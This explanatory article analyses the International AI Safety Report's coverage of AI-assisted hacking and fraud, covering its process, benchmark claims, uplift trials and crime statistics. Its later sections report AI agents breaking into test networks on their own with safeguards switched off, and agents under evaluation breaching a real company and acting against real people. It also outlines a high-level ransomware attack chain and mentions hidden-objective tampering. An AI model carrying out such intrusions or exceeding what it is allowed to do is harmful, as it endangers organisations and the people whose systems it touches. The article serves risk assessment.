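# The International AI Safety Report on AI, cyberattacks and fraud

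## What is the International AI Safety Report, and how does it reach its judgements?

The International AI Safety Report is a government-backed review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. Its writers gather existing research from academics, companies and public agencies, and judge how much it shows about what these systems can do, what harm they may cause and how people can limit that harm. Every edition has covered criminal hacking and fraud, because criminals can also use AI's ability to write working software or convincing messages.

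### Mandate and editions

The project began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the countries there agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on the most advanced AI, and Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver it. A secretariat in the UK's AI Security Institute (until 2025 the AI Safety Institute) administers the project with staff at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montréal. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says Britain will provide the secretariat only until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home. It also says that neither governments nor industry influenced the content.

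The interim report, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024 for a summit in Seoul, with contributions from 75 experts. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris, with 96 contributors. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving too fast for a single annual report, so the team began to issue Key Updates, short reports between full editions. The first update covered new capabilities and their implications for risks such as hacking, and came out on 15 October 2025, according to the Australian government's *First key update* (2025). The second update, on technical safeguards and risk management, came out on 25 November. The second full edition, the 2026 report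 by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India, with more than 100 contributors.

No Key Update appears to have followed it. The Australian government revised its page on 1 June 2026 and still gave the number of Key Updates since January 2025 as two. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes a preliminary report on AI risks and opportunities from July 2026. That report is easy to mistake for a third Key Update, but it comes from a separate United Nations panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa.

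The report's dates matter to anyone who uses it as a guide to crime. Writing on the 2025 report stopped on 5 December 2024, and before publication Bengio had to add a note about OpenAI's o3, a model with much stronger test results than its predecessors. The 2026 report rests on evidence from before December 2025. By December 2026, its account of hacking and fraud was a year old, a gap its writers had themselves found too long for this field.

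### From first draft to final wording

More than 30 writers drafted the 2026 report under Bengio, two lead writers (Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl) and three chapter leads. Outside specialists read early drafts on their own subjects. The team then sent a consolidated draft to the Senior Advisers, to reviewers from industry and civil society, and to the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers considered the comments and incorporated them "where appropriate", as Bengio and colleagues put it.

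These reviewers have different interests. The 24 Senior Advisers are prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. The industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so some companies could comment on a draft that cites their own accounts of hackers. None of the reviewers had a vote on the wording. The evidence also includes some of the writers' own research. One of the four hacking tests charted in the 2026 report comes from a paper co-written by Vasilios Mavroudis, a member of the writing group.

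The panel includes serving officials, but it gives "technical feedback only" and endorses no policy. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) describes the panel's role in the interim and 2025 reports in more detail. The panel meets at least twice for each report, the secretariat collates its comments, and the Chair and secretariat look for consensus. If they cannot reach it, the Chair decides. He also makes the final decisions on scope, writers and wording. A panel member who still disagrees with a near-final draft may have that view printed in a footnote or an appendix, and the interim report has an appendix headed "Differing views". Bengio and colleagues do not mention this option in their account of the 2026 process.

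The UK government said that it took inspiration for the guiding principles from bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, but Bengio needs no such approval for the final text of the AI report. This avoids the slow negotiations over wording for which climate summaries are known, and it also means that a government's presence on the panel is weak evidence that it agrees with any given sentence.

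The 2024 rules also bar the writers from recommending policy, and the ban has carried over into the 2026 report. Each section on a risk ends with "Challenges for policymakers", where the writers describe a difficulty, mostly without suggesting what to do about it. On hacking, the difficulty is that defenders and attackers use the same methods to find weaknesses in software, so broad restrictions could hurt the people they are meant to protect. The writers add that policymakers "must" strike a balance between supporting open research and limiting the spread of offensive tools, which is a sort of advice, though it names no law or measure.

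### Who stands behind a sentence

According to its disclaimer, the 2026 report "does not necessarily represent" the views of the Chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government that supported the work. The disclaimers in the interim and 2025 versions leave out "necessarily". Bengio nonetheless has ultimate responsibility for all three reports.

A phrase such as "some experts are concerned" therefore means only that somebody has argued the point, usually in a work that the report cites. Readers can't infer from it how many people agree, whether any of them contributed to the report, or what Bengio thinks. The text seldom names the experts, so finding out who they are usually means following the reference number to the bibliography.

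In the 2026 report, "some" can give little indication of how many researchers hold a view. For example, the section on hacking discusses tampering, which is secret interference with an AI system during its development so that it behaves differently once in use. According to the report, some argue that attackers will be able to give more capable systems hidden objectives that are hard to detect, while other researchers believe that security measures will be enough to prevent this. The report cites the same reference for both positions, so "some" and "other" mark two sides of an argument, but the citations don't show how many researchers are on each side.

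Sentences without such a phrase deserve more weight. When Bengio and colleagues write that there is "strong evidence" of criminal groups using AI in their operations, they are stating the writing team's own judgement, which has been through every round of review.

### The United States and the 2026 report

Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce sat on the panel for both the interim and the 2025 reports. A membership list of 4 July 2025, in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, names another Commerce official, Abby Warren. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) still put the panel at 30 countries that November, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) lists 29, with only the United States missing. The change is easy to overlook because the 2026 report uses the phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations" throughout, a total that includes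 the European Union, the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) and the UN.

Bengio confirmed at publication that the United States had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. The reason is not public, and the Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment. The United States may have objected to the content, or it may have been pulling back from international agreements, as it did the month before when it left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. Researchers at Harvard, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology stayed on the writing team, so the change affects who endorses the report more than who wrote it, but the report now lacks the support of the country where most leading AI developers are based.

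### Where hacking and fraud appear, and what the asterisk means

The two full editions cover hacking and fraud in separate sections and have no chapter on crime. Section 2.1.3 covers hacking and is titled "Cyber offence" in 2025 and "Cyberattacks" in 2026. Section 2.1.1 covers fraud, blackmail, defamation and sexual imagery made without consent, all in a few pages. It is titled "Harm to individuals through fake content" in 2025 and "AI-generated content and criminal activity" in 2026.

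This division leaves plain, well-written scam emails without a section of their own, though they are one of the most familiar forms of online crime. They involve neither a fake face nor a software flaw. Section 2.1.1 is about fake media, so its typical fraud is a cloned voice or a deepfake (AI-made audio or video showing a real person saying or doing what they did not). Section 2.1.3 is about breaking into computers, and it excludes phishing (fraudulent messages that lure people into giving up passwords or money) except in one table, where it appears "for comparison".

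The 2026 report narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It still covers hacking and fraud, but no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright or environmental impacts.

In both sections, numbers in round brackets refer to the bibliography, and an asterisk after a number marks a source from an AI company. Among the example models in the 2026 report, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have an asterisk, but Apertus, which Swiss public institutions built, does not. The asterisk is only a rough guide to commercial involvement. AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein structures, has no asterisk, while ransomware statistics from security companies do.

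An asterisk on a citation means that the publisher may have a commercial stake in the finding, and asterisks are common in the citations on hacking. The 2026 report has a table of threats that sets trends in crime beside evidence of AI use, and every citation in its rows on data theft and on building attack tools has one. Many of these sources are threat-intelligence reports, in which a company or agency describes attackers it has observed. The 2024 rules allow sources without peer review if they are of high quality, so an asterisk does not indicate an error. But the possible commercial stake is a weakness when so few other sources exist.

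### The attack chain

Bengio and colleagues adapted even the diagram that organises the section on hacking from a source with an asterisk, a 2025 paper by Rodriguez and others at Google DeepMind. The diagram shows the attack chain, which is the series of stages in a cyberattack, from surveying a target to stealing data or demanding a ransom. The stages are easier to follow in an invented but ordinary case of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

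Suppose a gang wants money from a mid-sized maker of machine parts. In the first stage, reconnaissance, its members scan the internet for the firm's computers, read staff profiles, and learn that employees log in from home through a server running old software. That software has a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker can exploit. The supplier published a repair, or patch, weeks ago, but the firm has not installed it. According to the 2026 report, groups with links to states have already used AI systems to analyse published vulnerabilities.

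Next the gang needs the ransomware and an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the vulnerability. It can write both or buy them. Bengio and colleagues describe underground marketplaces that sell ready-made AI tools and AI-generated ransomware to people who could not make them themselves.

The gang then runs the exploit against the server to get in. If the firm had installed the patch, the gang might have turned to social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up money or access. For example, a caller with a cloned voice could pose as the finance director and ask the help desk for a new password. The 2026 report covers this trick under fake content, in section 2.1.1, although the gang could use it for the same break-in.

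Once inside, the gang creates accounts for itself to keep its access, collects employees' usernames and passwords, and moves from one machine to the next until it reaches the file servers and the backups. It also has to avoid detection by antivirus software. Security researchers have found experimental malicious software that contacts an AI service while running to generate code for evading detection. The 2026 report adds that such programs are fragile because they stop working when the provider closes the attacker's account.

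In the last stage, the gang carries out its objective. It copies customer contracts and payroll records, encrypts the originals, and leaves a note demanding payment and threatening to publish the copies if the firm refuses. The victim may not learn of the attack until this point, perhaps weeks after the first scan.

The chain also helps readers interpret test results. Many of the tests cited in the report are capture-the-flag exercises, hacking contests with set puzzles that both people and AI systems can attempt. A puzzle usually covers one stage, such as finding a flaw in a given program. To extort the machine-parts firm, the gang has to complete every stage in order and recover when something fails, and a high score on one stage is little evidence that an AI system could do that.

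Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than with the tools they had before, and it also depends on who is using the AI. If nobody in the gang could have written the exploit and an AI system writes it for them, the firm faces an attack that would not otherwise have happened. The report's debate about low-skill actors concerns people in that position, who could not carry out a given attack unaided. If the gang includes a skilled programmer who would have finished the exploit anyway, AI saves a few days, which the gang may use to attack a second victim.

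## Does the report find that AI helps unskilled attackers more than skilled ones?

Every edition of the International AI Safety Report concludes that AI helps both skilled and unskilled attackers, but none says which group gains more. The closest comparison is in the 2026 edition's section on biological weapons, which mentions an "ongoing debate" about whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or enables novices. The section on hacking has no such statement.

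The report's editions make three claims, often together: that AI lets low-skill actors attempt attacks they couldn't before, that it saves skilled actors time, and that it can replace the human operator. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. A spy agency writing its scripts faster doesn't show that a teenager can break into a hospital's network. And if an AI system can run a whole attack alone, the skill of the person who started it matters much less.

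### What low-skill attackers can attempt

The interim report said only that AI "may" lower the barrier to sophisticated attacks, so that the number of people capable of them "might" increase. Its example was a novice who gives a model some security textbooks and points it at a website. The model tries one attack after another until something works, then sends the novice the details. At the time, this worked for simple attacks, such as those on very insecure sites.

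The 2025 report is firmer. Its summary of the hacking section says that AI lowers "technical barriers", but also that "expert knowledge is still essential". Both can be true because AI makes individual steps of the attack chain easier, but an attacker has to complete all of them. In the example of the gang that wanted to extort a maker of machine parts, a member who has never written code can use a chatbot to scan the firm's computers and produce something that looks like a working exploit. If the exploit then crashes the server instead of opening it, an expert might see that the server runs a slightly different version of the software and change two lines, but the novice does not know what to ask. The 2025 report judged, as the May 2024 report had, that experts still had to supply a good deal of specialist knowledge to make AI effective at this stage.

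The October 2025 update cites Europol, the EU's police agency, on the spread of malicious language models across the open and dark web. The 2026 report adds that underground marketplaces sell ready-made AI tools and AI-generated ransomware. Ready-made tools take less skill to use than a chatbot because the buyer doesn't have to know what to ask for. But the report's sources on these marketplaces are Anthropic and Google, and evidence that the tools are on sale doesn't show that buyers succeed with them.

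The 2026 report's most direct judgement about low-skill actors is in its table of crime trends. The writers think some data thieves would be unlikely to launch their attacks without AI, but in the next row they say it is unclear whether AI has enabled substantial attacks beyond the attackers' own skill level.

### How much time skilled attackers save

The evidence on skilled actors is more specific, because AI companies can see what their users ask for. According to the 2025 report, state-sponsored groups had used AI to translate technical papers, research satellite communications, fix faulty scripts and hide malicious software. The 2026 report lists similar uses by state-linked groups, including writing code for hacking tools. A trained hacker could do all of this without AI, but more slowly. That fits the International AI Safety Report's view that AI has so far mostly sped up or scaled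 up existing methods of attack.

No edition gives a figure for the hours saved. The closest figure in the 2026 report comes from Anthropic, which reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decision points. If human effort were the only constraint, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. That gain goes to people who already know how to make the critical decisions.

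Skill also affects how much people gain from AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes an in-person hacking contest in which experts wrote prompts with more technical detail and got better results. Novices wrote poor prompts, which led to errors and failed tasks.

### Could AI replace the operator?

In May 2024 the writers found that AI could solve basic exercises by itself but could not carry out tasks with many steps. Scores in the 2025 report show how quickly AI improved at the basic exercises. Some come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, for systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. On material from that challenge, OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) detected 79% of the vulnerabilities, while GPT-4o (May 2024) detected 21%.

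Scores were much lower on Cybench, a set of professional-level capture-the-flag puzzles. Claude 3 Opus scored 10% in March 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17.5% in June. Without guidance, no model solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest expert teams more than 11 minutes. The puzzles the models did solve were not trivial, given how skilled those teams were, but an intrusion into a company can take weeks. The International AI Safety Report concluded that no published system had yet broken into a real network by itself.

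Bengio's late note on o3 did not change that conclusion but made it less certain. The tests in his note covered mathematics, abstract reasoning, science and software engineering, but not hacking. He pointed out that earlier gains in programming and science had produced more evidence of cyber risk. He therefore asked readers to remember that AI had become more capable since the report was written, though he had no information to confirm or rule out major new risks.

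A year later the results were better but still uneven. According to the 2026 report, one AI system placed in the top 3% at picoCTF 2025, a high-school-level contest, but solved nothing at PlaidCTF, a professional one. In longer attacks, AI systems issued irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation and failed to recover from simple errors. People therefore still set the strategy, divided the operation into manageable tasks and intervened when the AI got stuck. The October 2025 update had already called this kind of collaboration the main near-term threat. By the time of the 2026 report, nobody had reported an attack that AI carried out alone from start to finish.

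### Where "77%" and "top 5%" come from

The 2026 report combines results from two unrelated contests into one claim. In the key points of its hacking section, the report states that one AI agent found 77% of the flaws in a set of real programs, and that this score ranked it among the top 5% of more than 400 teams, most of them human. The body text links the 77% to flaws that the organisers planted in the final of DARPA's challenge, where no human teams competed. *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the challenge, describes the entrants as fully autonomous systems.

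Axios reported in August 2025 that the seven finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had together found 77% of 70 planted flaws, so the figure does not describe a single system. An editor's note in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) corrects the number of planted flaws to 63, which raises the combined score to 86%. The report's October 2025 update had already made the mistake of crediting the 77% to "one AI system".

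The "top 5%" matches the result that *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports from a different contest, AI vs. Humans. The 2026 report lists the paper in its bibliography.

| | DARPA's final | AI vs. Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Results in August 2025 | 14–16 March 2025 |
| Entrants | Seven autonomous systems | 403 registered teams, mostly human |
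| Task | Find and repair flaws in 54 million lines of code | Solve 20 puzzles in cryptography and reverse engineering |
| Result | 54 planted flaws found by all seven together | Best AI agent 20th, with 19 puzzles solved |

Even the correct version of the "top 5%" claim makes the AI look slightly better than it was. Only 158 of the 403 teams solved anything, and among those the best agent was in the top 13%. Petrov and Volkov had also chosen puzzles that an agent could solve without contacting another machine. A week later, at a contest called Cyber Apocalypse, about two-thirds of the puzzles required such contact. The same agent solved 20 of the 62 puzzles and came 859th out of 8,129 teams.

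The 2026 report leaves out some evidence about skill from the two contests. The agent that came 20th in AI vs. Humans took its developers about 500 hours to build. An off-the-shelf coding assistant, given instructions for this kind of puzzle, came 21st and solved the same number. At Cyber Apocalypse, the 500-hour agent solved 20 puzzles and the off-the-shelf assistant solved five, because the assistant's set-up was not designed to interact with other machines. Expert preparation made a large difference only at Cyber Apocalypse, which had the more complex and realistic format.

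By the end of 2025, such puzzles had lost much of their value as a test. The 500-hour agent captured 41 of 45 flags and won a $50,000 first prize, and its developers called puzzle-style contests "a solved game" in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025). They have a product to promote, but they also argued for contests in which teams attack and defend live systems, where they thought people still had the advantage.

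### The value of a person who repairs mistakes

A simple calculation shows why people remained so useful. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, the AI completes each one 95% of the time, and a single failure ends the attack. The AI alone would complete all 20 steps about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). If a person notices and repairs half of the failures, each step succeeds 97.5% of the time and the whole attack about 60% of the time. If the person repairs four failures in five, the whole attack succeeds about 82% of the time.

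The 2025 report noted that AI often produces near misses, which someone with moderate experience could easily fix. Most benchmarks count a near miss as a failure, so they can understate what a person and an AI system could do together. The near misses also suggest that the AI of 2024 and 2025 may have been most useful to moderately skilled attackers, because a complete novice would not have recognised the mistake and an expert had less need of the AI.

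This advantage shrinks as AI improves. At 99.5% reliability per step, the AI completes the 20-step attack by itself about 90% of the time, so even a human partner who made no mistakes could raise that by only about ten percentage points.

### Has anyone measured the uplift?

To measure uplift, researchers have to give AI to a randomly chosen group and compare its performance with that of a group without AI. Contest scores don't provide this comparison. Neither full edition describes such a trial in its section on hacking, although the 2026 report discusses several uplift studies on biological weapons. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study on hacking that the 2026 report cites, but it is about defenders. AI helped its 58 participants recognise phishing emails and detect intrusions.

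While the 2026 report was being finished, RAND, a non-profit research organisation, was running a trial of attackers commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute. The results came out in May 2026 in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 157 people of different skill levels three complete attack chains to work through. Half had access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had none.

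AI's effect on completing a chain was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not statistically significant either. The results suggest that AI helps novices more, but they don't establish it.

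The novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think that AI gave the novices some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every stage. Because of safeguards, the models refused a request from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants needed at least three follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the benefit of models with safeguards, and an attacker using a model without them might have gained more.

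### Whole attacks without a person

The 2026 report found that AI could not carry out whole attacks alone. That was reasonable on evidence from before December 2025, but it was out of date within months. The best evidence comes from the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, simulated networks that an AI system has to break into and move through. They test the long sequences of steps that capture-the-flag puzzles leave out.

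*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two of these ranges, a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Each time the researchers multiplied the computing power by a given factor, performance rose by about the same amount, and they saw no plateau. This matters for low-skill actors because they can buy computing power without knowing how to hack.

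In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the corporate attack. In later tests, the model completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Under the simple assumptions of the 20-step example, a 60% success rate over 32 steps means that each step succeeds about 98.4% of the time.

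The simulated company was small and weakly defended, so the institute built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, as Constantin (2026) noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

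In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power. The test differed from a real attack in important ways. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. A real company might have detected the intrusion, and the public version of the model might have refused to attempt it. But these limits concern defences and safeguards, whereas the failures described in the 2026 International AI Safety Report were losing context and failing to recover from errors. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) treats the progress as a change in the risk to all organisations.

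AI agents have also affected real systems. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes agents acting against real people during one of the institute's own tests. No criminals were behind these incidents. None of the criminal cases cited in the 2026 report was fully autonomous, and laboratory results cannot show whether a criminal has run a fully autonomous attack since the report.

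The 2026 evidence changes the answer for novices. In June, RAND followed its trial with a comparison of AI agents and people, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). It found that the AI of April 2026 made hacking capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. Participants in the earlier trial had struggled to complete the attacks even with AI assistance. An agent can carry out the steps itself, so it adds most for people who could not have done any of them, provided that the developer's safeguards do not block the attack.

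## How much fraud and cybercrime does the report attribute to AI, and what could it not measure?

No edition of the International AI Safety Report gives a figure for the share of fraud or hacking that AI causes. The report describes individual cases of fraud and explains why nobody has counted them. A table in the 2026 edition rates AI's contribution to four kinds of hacking attack in words such as "very likely" and "limited".

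### How criminals impersonate executives and relatives

Most of the AI-assisted frauds in the report are impersonations. Suppose the gang that attacked the maker of machine parts had wanted a bank transfer instead of a ransom. It could use a commercial service to clone the managing director's voice from an online interview. A chatbot could then write a few emails in the director's style about a confidential purchase. When the gang phones the finance department in the director's voice to ask for an urgent payment, the emails make the request plausible and the voice makes the employee less likely to check it. A more ambitious gang might put a deepfake of the director on a video call.

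The same trick takes less preparation when the target is a family. A parent gets a call in their child's voice about an accident or an arrest and is told to send money at once. In the cases that both full editions draw on, executives transferred millions, while ordinary people sent smaller sums to someone they believed was a loved one. Criminals can also use a cloned voice or face to approve a transfer or open a bank account in the victim's name.

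### What changed between the 2025 and 2026 reports

In 2025 the International AI Safety Report called most accounts of harm from fake content "anecdotal" and named the prevalence of deepfake financial fraud as a key gap in the evidence. It suggested that underreporting might be partly to blame, because institutions hesitate to disclose such frauds and individuals are embarrassed. One of its few new figures came from the UK, where 43% of people aged 16 and over said they had seen at least one deepfake online in the previous six months. That figure measures exposure rather than fraud, and some of those deepfakes may have been jokes.

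The 2026 report is firmer about how easily criminals can get the tools. It states that accessible AI tools have "substantially lowered the barrier" to making harmful fake content at scale, because many are cheap or free, need no technical expertise and let users stay anonymous. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) gives an example of the cost. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of American voters got a phone call in a cloned version of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote. A magician had made the audio for $150, using a service that offers voice cloning from $5 a month.

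Cheap tools make fraud easier to attempt, but the International AI Safety Report still had no systematic data on how often it happens or how much it costs. The report includes a chart from the OECD's database of AI incidents, which shows a large rise since 2021 in reported events involving AI-generated content. The chart does not isolate fraud, and the count can rise because people report a larger share of incidents. The same section covers sexual imagery, for which population surveys do exist. Across ten countries, 2.2% of respondents said someone had made such images of them without consent. The report cites no equivalent survey of deepfake fraud.

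Software can't yet fill the gap by telling fake recordings from real ones. The 2026 report cites a study in which detection tools performed about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes than on the usual test sets. Victims who don't notice that a voice was cloned will also report the crime as ordinary fraud, if they report it at all.

### Why a convincing fake is not a measure of money lost

The 2026 report has no crime statistics to draw on, so it cites experiments to show that fake content has become harder to recognise. In one, people who had chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five minutes mistook its text for a human's 77% of the time. In another, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time.

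The report does not compare the 77% with a figure for real people. The abstract of the paper it cites, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), gives 54% for the older GPT-4. In a preprint with the same title, Jones and Bergen (2024) found that participants judged real people to be human only 67% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 22% of the time. A score of 54% is therefore closer to a real person's than it seems, and a score of 77% is less meaningful without the score for real people in the same experiment.

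The 80% comes from Barrington and colleagues, who ran two experiments. In the first, 304 people heard pairs of short clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, they said yes about 80% of the time. They rarely said yes to two different people with similar voices, so they weren't just saying yes to every pair. In the second experiment, 300 other people heard single clips and judged whether each voice was real or AI-generated. They recognised the clones as AI-generated 61% of the time.

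According to the 2026 report, listeners "mistook AI-generated voices for real speakers" 80% of the time, but this figure does not measure how often people fail to detect AI. Listeners who knew they were looking for clones missed only 39% of them. The experiment behind the 80% figure is still closer to a fraud, because nobody had warned the listeners about AI and victims don't usually expect it either. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) also reports that listeners tend to label cloned voices as human, an error that favours the fraudster.

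The clips averaged about five seconds, though, and the voices belonged to strangers. A parent on the phone has heard their child's voice for years but may be frightened and listening on a bad line, so the experiment can't show whether a parent would do better or worse than its participants.

None of the participants stood to lose money. In a real fraud, the victim has to answer the call, believe the story as well as the voice, and send the money, and the bank has to let the payment through. Even then, the loss may not be final. According to FBI material cited in *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), one FBI team freezes or recovers roughly 70% of the funds in certain cases of business email fraud. An estimate of AI's effect would also have to subtract the victims who would have paid an ordinary caller with a good story.

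### How the 2026 report rates AI's contribution

The 2026 report's table of trends covers 2024 to 2025. For each kind of attack, it lists evidence of a trend, evidence that attackers use AI, and a judgement on whether AI contributed to the trend.

| Kind of attack | Trend | AI's contribution | Citations with an asterisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Increase, including a 32% rise in "identity-based attacks" in the first half of 2025 | Very likely | 4 of 5 |
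| Influence operations | Sustained high levels | Likely | 3 of 5 |
| Theft of data and passwords | Increase, including 92.7% more data stolen by ten major ransomware families | Limited, and probably secondary to other factors | 6 of 6 |
| Developing attacks and turning them into weapons | Increase, with criminals exploiting new vulnerabilities faster | Some, but probably secondary to other factors | 3 of 3 |

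The "very likely" in the first row is based on the task being clearly within AI's abilities and on several sources reporting that multiple attackers use AI for it. Both are good evidence that AI contributed something, but they don't show how much. The 32% also covers more than phishing, because identity-based attacks include guessing passwords. One quotation under the heading "Confirmed AI capabilities" is only a suggestion that the escalation "may reflect" attackers' use of AI.

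Influence operations, in the second row, are covert campaigns to sway opinion, and many do not involve theft or fraud. Part of the evidence for the trend is a forecast that such activity will continue and almost certainly grow.

The row on data theft shows large rises but only three examples of AI use: an attacker who relied heavily on Claude to write malicious software, a program that used AI to change its own behaviour while running, and a ransomware group whose script for destroying data was probably AI-written. These examples can't explain a near-doubling in stolen data, so "limited" seems right.

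FunkSec, a ransomware group described in Proxyrack's *Global Cybercrime Report 2026* (2026), is a possible example for the last row, AI taking attackers beyond their own skill. Its developers told researchers that they were not coders, and they used AI to produce working malicious software. The group reportedly claimed 113 victims by March 2025, but ransomware gangs have reasons to exaggerate, and Proxyrack, the source, is a company that sells internet services.

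The table's most confident judgement, "very likely", is therefore about phishing and deepfakes, which are outside the scope of the section on hacking, so it is not the report's view of AI and hacking. The judgement would belong in the section on fraud, but the International AI Safety Report does not repeat it there. That section describes how much AI increases the risk overall as difficult to assess.

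The section on hacking is not quite consistent either. According to its key points, it is uncertain whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. The report later states that AI is contributing to observed increases in "attack speed and scale", with an unknown effect on how often attacks happen. The more cautious statement in the key points fits the table better.

### What the writers could not measure

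The gaps in the evidence bias the estimate in different directions. Underreporting makes the total amount of crime look too small, but it distorts the trend only if the fraction of victims who report changes from year to year. Nobody can be sure that fraction stays the same, because victims of a new kind of fraud might be too embarrassed to report it at first and more willing after it gets publicity.

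Attribution is a more serious problem for the table because it affects the trends. Suppose 1,000 attacks take place each year, and better software raises the share that security teams detect from 50% to 66%. Recorded attacks would rise by 32%, from 500 to 660, with no additional crime. The same figures would appear if attacks had risen by 10% and detection had improved from 50% to 60%.

The error can also hide an increase in attacks. If AI helped criminals launch 1,320 attacks in the second year but made them harder to notice, so that only 38% were detected, the record would show about 500 in both years. The International AI Safety Report warns that observed increases could come from AI or from better detection, and its sources rarely contain enough information to separate the two.

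The remaining gaps are in tests of what AI can do, and most of them make AI look less dangerous than it is. Scoring near misses as failures understates a model's ability, and so does a poor set-up. The security company XBOW reported that its own tools doubled GPT-5's hacking performance, which suggests that a developer's tests before release can miss much of a model's ability. The exception is test data that a model saw in training, which can make the model look more capable than it is because it can repeat an answer instead of working it out.

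Few studies measure people and AI working together, and tests of AI alone probably understate what the two can do together. RAND has since measured this directly in one trial of attackers, but the results were not conclusive.

A model's score can mislead in either direction if nobody knows how a person without AI would have done on the same task. Research on persuasion, which matters for fraud, has the same problem. Four of the seven experiments in the 2026 report's table on manipulation had no human comparison. Those four show that AI can change people's beliefs or behaviour, but not that a criminal would do better with AI than with a persuasive accomplice.

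### How far the evidence comes from companies

In the table of trends, 16 of the 19 citations are marked with an asterisk as company sources. One company source appears in all four rows and accounts for five of the citations. The International AI Safety Report says that AI developers increasingly report misuse by attackers, and all five supporting citations are to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The evidence on fraud depends less on companies because it also includes FBI warnings, academic work and public incident databases, but these mostly collect individual cases.

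Company evidence is worth using because often nobody else has it. An AI developer can read an attacker's requests, including the ones that failed, while the police see only the resulting crime. Security companies can examine malicious software on thousands of customers' machines. These reports are also not simply advertising, since it embarrasses a company to admit that criminals use its product. Google, for instance, describes language models as "essential tools" for state-backed attackers, who use them for research, choosing targets and writing phishing messages. The same publication includes a finding unlikely to alarm customers: Google had not observed such groups directly attacking leading AI models.

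However, a security company sells protection against the threats it describes, and an AI developer can use a report of banned accounts to show that its monitoring works. Outsiders usually cannot inspect the records. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and they see only their own users. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer without the developer's oversight, so criminals who do this will not appear in any developer's report.

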